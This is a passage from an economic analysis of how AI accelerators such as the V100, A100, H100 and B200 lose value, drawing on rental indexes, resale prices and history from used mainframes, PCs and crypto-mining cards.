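- Rents fall by 25% a year after that.
- Customers pay for 80% of the hours.
- Running the chip costs $0.50 for every hour, rented or not.
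- The discount rate is 10%, and the chip does not fail.

The 25% is a guess, but two sets of prices suggest a similar rate. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the rent of a GB300, a newer Blackwell product, at $6.75 an hour for one year and about $4.00 an hour on a fixed six-year contract. A rent that started at $6.75 and fell by 22% a year would average $4.00 over the six years. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median posted prices in November 2026 of $7.99 for a B200 and $0.99 for a V100, a design seven years older. That is a drop of 26% for each year of age, measured on one date, as Hulten and Wykoff's definition requires.

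*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates the running cost by multiplying the power drawn by the price of electricity and by the site's PUE (power usage effectiveness), which accounts for cooling and other overheads. It uses a PUE of 1.3 to 1.5 and adds 3% of the chip's purchase price a year for maintenance. An eight-H100 server draws 7.3 kilowatts on average, and electricity for American AI data centres costs roughly $0.14 to $0.21 per kilowatt-hour, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). At a chip price of $33,000, the running cost is $0.28 to $0.40 an hour for each H100. The example uses $0.50 to allow for staff and space as well.

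In the first year the chip earns 80% of $2.40, or $1.92, an hour. After costs, that leaves $1.42 an hour, or about $12,400 for the year. The surplus shrinks to about $900 in the fifth year, and in the sixth the rent no longer covers the running cost. The chip is worth the sum of the five years' discounted surpluses, about $24,400. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Change | Value today | Years it pays to run |
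|---|---|---|
| None | $24,400 | 5 |
| Rent starts at $2.70 | $29,600 | 6 |
| Rents fall by 40% a year | $17,300 | 3 |
| Customers pay for 60% of hours | $14,400 | 4 |
| Running cost is $1.00 an hour | $11,000 | 3 |
| Discount rate is 16% | $22,000 | 5 |
| 5% of chips fail each year | $22,100 | 5 |

Wear makes a modest difference here, which fits Ornn's view. The discount rate also makes a modest difference, because about three-quarters of this chip's value comes from its next two years, too soon for discounting to reduce it much. The rates lenders demand vary widely. Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave borrowed at about 5.9% with Meta's backing, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. By November 2026, buyers of such bonds wanted 15 to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

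If rents fall by 25% over the next year, as expected, the chip will then be worth $14,400, a loss of 41%. Its value falls faster than the rent because the running cost stays the same. If the rent is still $2.40 after a year, and buyers still expect it to fall by 25% a year, the chip will still be worth $24,400. If the rent has risen by 12.5%, to $2.70, the chip will be worth $29,600, which is 21% more than when it was a year newer. Rents actually rose by about 38% between October 2025 and March 2026.

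In Hulten's terms, revaluation has then outweighed ageing. The same leverage applies when rents fall, so an owner who bases plans on a year of rising rents could lose a lot.

### When to switch a chip off

An owner with spare power should run a chip as long as its rent covers the avoidable cost, which is what the owner would save by switching it off. This includes electricity and repairs, but not the purchase price or the lease on a building that would otherwise stand half empty. In the example, the chip is worth running until its rent drops below $0.63 an hour, since 80% of that is $0.50, the avoidable cost per hour.

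By this rule, very old chips can still be worth running. Electricity for a V100 at its rated 300 watts costs at most about $0.09 an hour at the prices and PUE above, while the median posted rent is $0.99 an hour. The margin is wide, although the rest of the server adds to the cost and a chip listed at that price may not find a customer.

Kshirsagar reported much thinner margins in a December 2025 note for Princeton CITP. H100s then rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, which the note describes as operating costs plus a small margin. That description is hard to reconcile with electricity and maintenance costs of $0.28 to $0.40 an hour for an H100. It might be accurate for a company that includes loan repayments or the full cost of its building in its operating costs, but those costs would not give the company a reason to switch the chip off.

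Where power is scarce, an old chip has to cover its avoidable cost and also earn more than a new chip would from the same electricity. Dividing Sarı's medians for November 2026 by each chip's rated power gives a rough comparison.

| Chip | Posted rent per hour | Rated power | Rent per kilowatt-hour of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $0.99 | 300 W | $3.30 |
| A100 | $1.94 | 400 W | $4.85 |
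| H100 | $3.92 | 700 W | $5.60 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 1,000 W | $7.99 |

Even the V100 brings in at least ten times what its electricity costs, so in a full data centre the price of power matters far less than which chip uses it.

At the rents posted so far, a B200 earns 43% more than an H100 from the same power, much less than the 25-fold gain in efficiency that Kshirsagar cites for Blackwell chips. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 does 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100. Larger gains are possible on work that suits the new chips' 4-bit arithmetic and fast links.

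The ranking also depends on which rental prices are used. Sarı's medians are asking prices and mix variants of each chip that draw different amounts of power. SemiAnalysis' index, which weights providers and includes a survey of H100 contracts, put a B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026 and an H100 at about $2.82. That is $3.68 per kilowatt-hour for the B200 and $4.03 for the older H100, so the H100 ranks higher.

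### Whether replacement pays

Higher earnings per kilowatt still have to pay for the new chip. An owner with a full site should replace when

(present value of the extra rent) + (resale of the old chips) > (price of the new chips).

Ten H100s and seven B200s have the same total rated power, 7 kilowatts. At Sarı's rents, with customers paying for 80% of the hours, the B200s would bring in about $117,000 more than the H100s in the first year. If all rents fall by 25% a year, five years of this extra income are worth $286,000 today at a 10% discount rate. Seven B200s cost $310,000 at *CEO-DC*'s price, so replacing the H100s with them loses $24,000 if the old chips can't be resold, and breaks even if they sell for about $2,400 each.

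That calculation leaves out the cost of the servers that house the new chips. IntuitionLabs cites a third-party estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight B200s. At the middle of that range, the break-even resale price rises to about $10,800. If the H100s sold for $15,000 each, the swap would pay with or without the server cost included. At SemiAnalysis' spring rents, it would not pay unless the old chips sold for more than the new ones cost.

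A data centre that is short of power does not automatically get rid of its old chips, because it needs a buyer who has the power to run them. Kshirsagar argues that anyone who buys a used H100 must also have cooling, networking and expertise, so the potential buyers are mostly the same companies that might be selling. If all of them are short of power at once, resale prices will be low, which makes it more attractive to keep the old chips running.

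The cost of a place to run the chip may also explain why used chips sell for so little compared with the rent they can earn. Used 40 GB A100s sold for $1,900 in March 2026, according to *DumpsterCluster*. At November's median posted rent of $1.94 an hour, a buyer would recover that in about six weeks of continuous rental. Few buyers can, because that rent is for a chip in a working server with a network, a building and customers. The formula gives the chip's value in that setting, so an owner who removes the chip and sells it gets much less.

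### The value cascade

Many defenders of long accounting lives rely on the "value cascade", the idea that chips move to less demanding work as they age. In the version from theCUBE Research, published as SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), a GPU trains large models in its first two years and answers users in real time in years three and four. In years five and six it does batch work, such as processing documents overnight. (Many of the companies that theCUBE writes about are its sponsors or clients.)

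The physical part of this claim is sound. Jean Zay already moves its GPUs to lighter work after five or six years, and *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* spreads their manufacturing emissions over ten years for that reason. According to Fortune (2025), the research firm Alpine Macro argues that software improvements written for new chips also speed up old ones such as the A100. Ornn adds that an A100 kept busy with large batches can do the work more cheaply than an expensive, partly idle B200.

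But a chip can pass through all three stages of the cascade and still lose most of its value. The cascade describes the work old chips can do, while the dispute is over how much anyone will pay for it.

Kshirsagar objects that each new generation of chips undercuts the one before, and compares this with Tesla, which cut the prices of its new cars and saw used ones lose 25 to 30% of their value in a year. Nvidia can have the same effect without cutting prices, by selling a better chip at a similar price per unit of work. Buyers further down the market also have to buy the old chips before the next generation arrives. Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough of these buyers, because Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year and most businesses rent their computing.

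This assumes that customers can get a new chip instead of renting an old one, which was often untrue in 2026. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out across all GPU types early in the year, and in November Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings. When the new chips are taken, the remaining customers bid for the old ones.

Kshirsagar also proposed a test. If the cascade worked, rents would form tiers, with newer chips at a clear premium. They did in November 2026, when the median posted rent for each of the four generations in the table was about half that of the next. But tiers are easier to sustain in a year of shortage, so the evidence would be stronger if they survived a year in which B200s were easy to get.

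Defenders of long accounting lives must assume that demand for inference and batch work grows as fast as older chips become available from training, and that new chips do not also take over that work. Even theCUBE expects the pace of new releases to shorten accounting lives from six years to about five.

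## What used and rented accelerators have sold for

An accelerator's sale price and rental price do not always move together. In early 2026 a used 40 GB A100 cost 84% less than a new one had at launch, while rents for A100s were rising.

### Two chips on eBay

Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for used 16 GB V100s and 40 GB A100s, and fitted this curve to each:

P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β).

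P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since launch. At age τ, the price has fallen to 37% of P₀. The price falls by the same percentage every month if β is 1, and by a growing percentage if β is above 1.

| Chip | Launch | Launch price | Price in March 2026 | Fall | τ (months) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16 GB | May 2018 | $10,000 | $60 | 99.4% | 48.3 | 2.43 |
| A100 40 GB | May 2020 | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84.2% | 61.7 | 4.66 |

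Both values of β are well above 1, which Cao and colleagues attribute to obsolescence. On the A100's curve, the chip lost only 8% of its price in its first three years but was losing about 11% a month by March 2026.

The curves are fitted to only a few prices, none of them from a chip's first three years, when data centres were still using the chips and bulk prices did not exist. Their R² values are 1.000 and 0.9997, where 1 means that the curve passes through every point. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass close to a handful of points without describing prices before, between or after them. The A100's curve reaches about $5 by May 2028.

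The team bought V100s for $215 each in May 2024 and $170 each in July 2024. The curve gives $715 and $596 for those months, more than three times what the team paid. A steady loss of 48% a year, which also takes the V100 from $10,000 to $60, gives $199 and $178. So the V100 may well have lost value at a fairly constant rate.

The same method gives the A100 a steady loss of 27% a year and a price of about $960 in May 2028. This estimate is based on only two data points, so it is too uncertain to rely on, but at that price the chip might at least be worth shipping.

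### Used chips that gained value

According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, when the retail price was $25,000 to $40,000. Prices then dropped sharply. By March 2026, Cao and colleagues gave the price of a used H100, without a server, as $18,500.

Barkr, which tracks resale prices, found they were rising by then. Its index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, its highest value so far. Barkr estimates a separate price level for each GPU model and each month, so the index doesn't rise just because sellers list more of the expensive models. Every model aged 20 months over that period, so in Hulten's terms, revaluation more than made up for ageing.

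V100s did not follow the average. Those that cost Cao and colleagues $170 in July 2024 had lost about two-thirds of their value by March 2026.

### Why quotes for "an A100" differ

Published prices for an A100 in 2026 ranged from $1,900 to $12,000. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) gives several prices for the 40 GB version alone, and Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* gives one for the 80 GB version.

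| Price | What it buys | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | Used, 40 GB, on eBay | March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| $2,000–4,000 | Used, 40 GB, on eBay | September 2026 | A Reddit commenter, quoted by Laurent |
| $5,800 | Used, without a server | March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| $7,800 | Refurbished, 40 GB, from a specialist | September 2026 | Laurent |
| $9,490 | 80 GB | August 2026 | Stoa |
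| $10,000–12,000 | New, 40 GB | September 2026 | Laurent |

Differences in memory explain part of the price spread. The $5,800 chip probably has 80 GB, since Cao and colleagues use that version in their hardware comparison.

The format also matters. A loose SXM module has fewer possible buyers than a card that fits an ordinary server.

Sellers of whole servers often quote a price per GPU that includes the processors, memory, network cards and case. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of its hardware price index put a refurbished server with eight H100s at $246,000, or $30,750 per GPU, and a new one at $324,438. The bare H100 on Cao and colleagues' list cost much less than the price per GPU of either server. For older chips, the rest of the machine can cost more than the GPUs. The 128 V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster accounted for $7,680 of its $22,000 replacement cost.

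Most of these are asking prices, which tend to overstate what buyers pay because overpriced chips stay listed longer than cheap ones. Stoa also labels the price levels in its quote tool as illustrative. Refurbished chips may come with testing and a warranty, which eBay sellers seldom offer.

### The fall in H100 rents, 2023 to 2025

H100 rents fell from over $8 an hour at their peak to $2.10 on 17 December 2025, according to Kshirsagar's note for Princeton CITP, which takes the later figure from the data company Silicon Data. The fall was smaller for customers who signed long contracts. SemiAnalysis publishes two price histories for the H100. One is a composite of prices across the market, and the other shows the middle half of prices for one-year contracts.

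| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $1.45–2.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and the midpoint for one-year contracts fell by 43%. The 43% fall is closer to what most owners experienced, because contracts of six months or more make up most of the rental market. SemiAnalysis explains that neoclouds had plenty of spare GPUs until late 2025 and competed on price to keep them in use before the next generation arrived.

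### The rise in 2026

Rents then rose for every recent generation. Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents for A100s, H100s and B200s at neoclouds had all risen 15 to 20% since January, after falling in 2025. By 22 November, Silicon Data's H100 index had reached about $3.11, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). The index was still below where it started in September 2024.

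The B200's rent rose fastest. The investor Tunguz reported that it more than doubled on Ornn's index in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in April. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives later figures.

| B200 rent per hour | April 2026 | Early September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | $4.95 | $6.38 | $8.92 |
| SemiAnalysis | $3.68 | $5.52 | $6.62 |

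Ornn's price for a B200 is about 35% higher than SemiAnalysis' in both April and December, but both indexes rose by 80% between those dates.

Sarı groups posted on-demand rents by chip release date and finds that only the oldest group's median fell, from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, such as the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The newest group's median rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the B200 and B300, which are expensive to rent, became available.

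### Why the indexes disagree

These five H100 readings span less than three months of 2026. 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports the September figure, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports both October figures.

| Date | Price per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September | $3.28 | Ornn's index |
| 16 October | $2.74 | Completed rentals from neoclouds |
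| 12–18 October | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised on-demand prices |
| 6 November | $3.92 | Median posted price, collected by Sarı |
| 22 November | $3.11 | Silicon Data's index |

Advertised rental prices are usually higher than what customers pay, for the same reason as on eBay. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider also typically leaves its on-demand price unchanged until nearly all its GPUs are rented or too many are idle. The advertised price can therefore stay flat during a shortage, even when customers can find nothing to rent.

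Rental prices also depend heavily on contract length. In late 2023, an on-demand H100 cost far more to rent than one on a one-year contract.

Index makers also process their data differently. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, rejects implausibly large jumps, and blends in new survey results gradually. This steadies its composite but can hide changes. For example, the midpoint of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. It can move much faster; 정 notes that Ornn's H100 rent ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 within 30 days.

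All three companies also have business interests in this market. Ornn sells products for hedging against price changes, SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, and Silicon Data is affiliated with the broker Compute Exchange. CF Benchmarks (2026), which launched its own H100 index in July, observed that no single transparent reference price was widely established. Until one is, it is safer to follow a single index over time than to compare prices from different indexes. In early March, for example, Ornn's figure for a B200 was lower than SemiAnalysis' figure for an H100.

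### A100 contracts into 2029

CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the design came out. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, announced this on an earnings call in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. He said that prices for earlier generations were "at or above" what they had been years ago. In November 2025 he had said that a batch of H100s coming off contract was immediately rented again at 95% of the original price. A quarter after the August call, the company reported that its prices for Ampere and Hopper chips had risen 30 to 50% in three months, according to 星島日報.

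CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips, so it has good reason to publicise such deals. But SemiAnalysis independently found customers renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

The contract is strong evidence that the chips work for longer than three years, but weaker evidence about their value, because a long contract can have a low price. The chips may also be newer than their design, depending on when CoreWeave bought them. The contract will probably keep these A100s in CoreWeave's data centres until 2029, which is bad news for anyone waiting to buy cheap ones.

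Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) estimates that the hourly price of renting an A100 on a five-year contract is 80% of the price on a one-month contract. The figure is 60% for an H100 and 54% for a B200. If the five-year price is simply the average rent expected over the period, these estimates imply that rents will fall by about 11% a year for the A100, 26% for the H100 and 32% for the B200. No one is obliged to trade at these estimated prices. Still, it makes sense that A100 rents would fall more slowly, because newer chips have already taken over the work for which the A100 was once the best choice.

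### November and December 2026

On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected several signs of it:

- SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips in its AI data centres, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to $10–12.
- Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53.
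- Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen by 24% since mid-October. Since early November its H200 index had fallen by 16% and its B200 index by about 9%.

SemiAnalysis told clients on 24 November that it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown". New American restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centres were also expected to free some capacity for others.

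Yet Сизов reported on 5 December that index makers were not worried. Ornn's head of markets described a small, one-off dip in on-demand rents after the restrictions took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, thought perhaps a gigawatt of computing would return to the market, which he called "a lot" but not enough to cause an extraordinary glut. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, so a gigawatt would power about 480,000.

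The two accounts are compatible, because rents were falling from a very high level. SpaceX's discounted $5 for an H200 was still more than the $4.56 on Ornn's index in early September. Rents for different chips also moved in different directions. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rent fell by 5.7% to $10.85, while the B200's rose by 4.7% to $9.52, as did the H100's and H200's by unstated amounts, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

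An index of completed rentals is also slow to reflect unrented servers, because they produce no transactions and affect the index only when their owners cut prices. The share of GPUs sitting idle would give an earlier warning. By these accounts, the market had loosened by early December, but rents had not collapsed.

### Why rents rose

One explanation is that new chips were scarce. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to H100s instead. SemiAnalysis adds that soaring memory prices led server makers to raise their own prices by even more, so some operators delayed or abandoned new data-centre projects. AI companies also renewed their leases on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips from other customers.

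Another explanation is that people wanted more inference. Ornn found that the share of listed A100s with a paying customer rose from 74% in March 2026 to 90% in September, while the number listed grew by 13% and their rent by 20%. Customers therefore rented about 37% more A100 capacity at a higher price, which a shortage of A100s alone could not produce. Ornn argues that open-weight models contributed to the rise in demand, because their users can choose the hardware. On one such model, gpt-oss-120b, A100s produced output more cheaply than H100s, although the two results came from different test set-ups. Ornn acknowledges that it has not shown open-weight models caused the rise. Some of the new customers may have rented A100s because they could not find H100s.

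Inference demand also explains less well why rents kept rising into the autumn. Phillips reports that use of AI was still surging in November but that growth in spending on it had slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

星島日報 reports that the financial website ZeroHedge proposed tight credit as a further cause. If lenders lend less against a given chip, companies that would have bought chips have to rent them, and fewer purchases also mean less new capacity for rent. SemiAnalysis had warned in July 2026 that lending to neoclouds depended on guarantees from highly rated companies and would stall once hyperscalers could guarantee no more. Nvidia has filled part of the gap by guaranteeing up to $118 billion for its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

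Sale prices offer a way to test this. Scarce chips and strong demand should raise both rents and resale prices. Tight credit should raise rents but hold resale prices down, because fewer people can afford to buy. In March 2026 Barkr's resale index was at a record while rents were climbing, so credit cannot have been the main cause then. It could have mattered more by November, when buyers of CoreWeave's bonds wanted returns of 15 to 16%. Scarcity and demand remain the best explanation for most of the year, and they are hard to separate because each increases the other.

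### Kshirsagar's three conditions

Kshirsagar's objections to the value cascade rest on three conditions that, according to the note for Princeton CITP, the resale market would have to meet:

1. There are enough buyers to absorb the old chips at meaningful prices.
2. New chips do not arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones.
3. Rents reflect strong demand for old chips.

In a December 2025 note, Kshirsagar judged that the market failed the third and described the hardware as "effectively being given away". Kshirsagar predicted that running H100s in power-constrained data centres would become untenable "at any rental price" once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

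That reading was doubtful even then, because an H100 cost 56% more to rent than an A100, a clear premium by Kshirsagar's own test. It looks much weaker now that the H100's rent has risen by 48% between 17 December 2025 and late November 2026 on Silicon Data's index, the same source Kshirsagar used, while Blackwell chips were entering service in large numbers. The third condition held for the A100 and H100 in 2026, but it did not hold for the oldest chips in Sarı's index.

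But high rents do not mean the first condition is met. Rents were high partly because owners kept their old chips in use instead of selling them, so there were few for buyers to absorb. Kshirsagar treats renting as similar to buying used, but an owner who wants to sell cannot count on renters to buy, since few of them have anywhere to run a chip.

The second condition will be harder to meet in 2027. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX will be looking for customers to rent its 50,000 H200s as the 2027 chips start to arrive.

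## How secondhand markets for computing equipment have developed

An accelerator that earns good rental income in its owner's data centre can still be hard to sell. A working secondary market needs many buyers and sellers, or the price depends on who is in the market at the time. Buyers must be able to judge quality, and one unit must be a fair substitute for another. Moving and installing the equipment must also cost little compared with its price. Older kinds of computing equipment met these conditions to very different degrees.

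### Lemons

As Titan showed, two cards of the same model and age can differ greatly in how much longer they are likely to last. The seller may know which one ran hot, but the buyer can't tell by looking at them.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how buyers' ignorance of quality can shrink or destroy a market. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) In a hypothetical market, used cards come in three equally common kinds, and every card is worth 20% more to a buyer than to its owner.

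| Past treatment | Worth to the owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cool rack, light use | $6,000 | $7,200 |
| Average | $4,000 | $4,800 |
| Hot rack, heavy use | $1,000 | $1,200 |

A buyer who can't tell the best cards from average or badly treated ones will pay at most their average value, $4,400. Owners of the best cards won't sell at that price. Once buyers realise this, they expect only average and badly treated cards, worth $3,000 to them on average, so the owners of average cards withdraw too. Only the badly treated cards sell, although a buyer and a seller could have gained from trading any of the cards.

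In Akerlof's example, the used-car market disappears completely because nobody will buy at any price. The quality x of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with x below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75p to buyers, less than the price. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to buyers.

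This reasoning depends on owners being able to keep their good cards. A data centre that clears a hall to make room for new machines sells good and bad cards together, so buyers in the first example could reasonably pay $4,400 for one picked at random. Buyers take a bigger risk with an owner who sells a few cards from a working fleet, because those may be the ones that kept failing.

Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and merchants who make a living by telling good products from bad. A dealer in used cards can run them under load, read their stored error counts, grade them and offer a warranty. In the first example, a $300 test is worthwhile for the average and well-treated cards, because trading one creates a gain of $800 or $1,200, but it isn't worthwhile for a $60 V100. Tests miss faults that haven't developed yet, such as the slow corrosion that made Titan's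 cards fail, so a cautious buyer wants a warranty from a dealer who will still be in business to honour it.

In September 2026, a refurbished 40 GB A100 was listed at roughly two to four times the reported eBay price. That difference is far more than a test costs, though some buyers may think the assurance of buying refurbished is worth it.

### IBM's mainframes

IBM removed most of this risk from the market for its used mainframes, the large computers that businesses and governments relied on before personal computers. For a monthly fee, it would maintain any machine that was in good working order and had been under an IBM maintenance agreement at its previous site. The fee could vary between models but not between units of the same model. Buyers therefore cared about the age of the design rather than the age of the particular machine, according to *Constant-Quality Price Change, Depreciation,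 and Retirement of Mainframe Computers* (Oliner, 1993).

Oliner collected 1,905 secondhand asking prices for 52 IBM models from a quarterly price guide covering 1970 to 1986, and fitted an equation of the form

ln P = f(t) + δτ + μ·NEW.

P is the price, f(t) captures general price changes over time, τ is the number of quarters since the model first shipped, and NEW marks unused machines. The estimate of δ was −0.087, so a model lost 1 − e^(−0.087 × 4), or 29%, of its value for each year of age. Accelerator rents in November 2026 showed a similar pattern and were 26% lower for each year of age, although sale prices usually fall faster than rents.

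Mainframes left service after about 6.5 years on average, mainly because better ones had appeared. But more than 40% of IBM's System/360 machines were still in use after ten years, compared with 5 to 15% of the two later families. If retired machines are counted as worthless, a group of mainframes kept about 46% of its original value after three years and 17.5% after five.

Oliner inferred these retirements from yearly counts of installed machines. The counts do not show where the retired machines went, and some may have gone to buyers abroad. The counts are therefore a poor guide to whether old mainframes widened access to computing.

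Other makers' mainframes had a much thinner secondhand market, and from 1978 the guide listed only IBM equipment. Nvidia shares IBM's advantage of being the brand most buyers want. But someone who buys a loose A100 on eBay gets nothing like IBM's maintenance contract.

### Personal computers

In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004) studied 3,112 prices of used Compaq and Gateway PCs, mostly from the 1990s. The prices came from a guide that surveyed dealers and averaged the prices of sales they completed within 30 days.

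Their method separates the falling price of new computers from other causes of depreciation. Suppose a $2,000 PC sells for $500 two years later, when an equally capable new one would cost $1,000. The used PC has kept 25% of its original price, while the equivalent new one costs 50% of that price. Dividing 25% by 50% gives q = 0.5. The fall in replacement cost explains the drop from $2,000 to $1,000, and other factors must explain the drop from $1,000 to $500.

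To find out what, they used the equation

ln q = a + b₁v + b₂v² + β·X + error,

where v is the PC's age and X measures how far it has fallen behind new models in speed, memory, disk size and processor generation. The constant a captures the immediate loss when a PC becomes secondhand. The average used PC had lost 77% of its original price, for these reasons:

| Cause | Average loss of value |
|---|---|
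| New computers of the same quality became cheaper | 66% |
| The PC fell behind current hardware and software | 28% |
| The PC became secondhand | 21% |
| Age | 7% |

The losses compound rather than add, and only approximately, because the estimates average over very different PCs. Still, wear can account for at most the 7%. When Geske and colleagues left out the measures of obsolescence, age appeared to reduce prices by about 13% a year. Treating a falling price as evidence that machines are wearing out makes the same mistake of attributing the effects of obsolescence to age.

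Geske and colleagues estimate that a PC lost almost none of its value when its processor was one generation behind, about 37% when it was two behind, and about 70% when it was three behind. The main reason was that programmers wrote new software for the latest machines. They add that two 200 MHz computers could not run a program that needed 400 MHz. Accelerators are more flexible, because operators can split a model across several old chips if they accept slower links between them.

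Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2004), in *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, used nearly 13,000 prices from 1985 to 2002 and found that a PC lost about half its remaining value every year, so it was almost worthless after five or six years. The V100 lost value at a very similar rate, but the A100 has declined more slowly, so accelerators won't necessarily all follow the PC. The PC's own depreciation rate has also changed over time, according to Byrne, Dunn and Pinto (2016), in *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers*.

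Used PCs lost value mainly because cheaper replacements became available. This was the weakest part of the comparison with accelerators in 2026, when accelerators were in short supply. If new accelerators become plentiful and cheap relative to their performance, the PC's history will be a better guide.

The 21% loss from becoming secondhand is smaller than the 40% loss for forklifts reported in earlier work that Geske and colleagues cite. They attribute the 21% loss to the costs of resale and installation and to the buyer's inability to choose the configuration. They doubt that defective PCs ("lemons") contributed much, because these are few and easy to spot. In Hashrate Index's price list, a refurbished server with eight H100s cost 24% less than a new one, which is similar to the 21% loss.

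### Cloud servers

A company with thousands of servers to retire usually uses an asset-disposition firm. The firm collects the machines, erases or shreds their disks, tests the rest and sells what it can, whole or in parts. Standard servers from makers such as Dell can go straight into another company's racks.

Hyperscalers design many of their own servers, and some of these need special racks and power supplies. Few outsiders can use those servers whole, but the processors and memory modules often work in other machines. Google and Microsoft run reuse programmes that recover parts from retired servers, keep some as spares, and send others for resale or recycling. A company's total for hardware "reused or recycled" is a poor measure of what reaches the secondhand market, because it also includes circuit boards melted down for their copper.

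This trade in parts matters to anyone who wants to use old accelerators, because the GPUs made up only about a third of the replacement cost of the V100 cluster in *DumpsterCluster*.

Accelerators are safer to resell than disks, because their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

### Mining cards, 2018 and 2022

Cryptocurrency miners ran graphics cards around the clock to earn new coins. Their case is the closest precedent for many GPU owners losing their reason to own GPUs at the same time.

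Cryptocurrency miners bought more than three million graphics cards for $776 million in 2017, according to a Jon Peddie Research estimate in AnandTech's *Cryptomining Inflated Prices Affect Q4 2017 Discrete Graphics Card Shipments*. Coin prices fell in 2018 and the miners stopped buying. GamesBeat reported that Nvidia was left with over 12 weeks' stock of mid-range cards, which would take one or two quarters to clear. Nvidia took a $57 million charge for older products, according to Peddie's *Nvidia's woes crypto giveth and taketh away*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that card prices had fallen more slowly than the company expected, and that this had slowed the recovery in sales.

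These figures are for new cards that Nvidia and its partners had not sold, so they are a better measure of the collapse in demand than of how many used cards miners sold. They also show that a glut can begin with unsold new stock, before owners retire any equipment.

The second wave was larger. On 15 September 2022 the cryptocurrency network Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, in a change known as the Merge. About 20 million GPUs had been mining Ethereum, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, which recorded eBay prices for the two weeks before the change.

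| Card | Price, August 2022 | Price, 1–14 September | Change | Sold, 1–14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $957 | $897 | −6.2% | 326 |
| RTX 3080 | $665 | $609 | −8.5% | 402 |
| RTX 3070 | $463 | $430 | −7.2% | 616 |
| RX 5700 XT | $276 | $218 | −21.0% | 385 |

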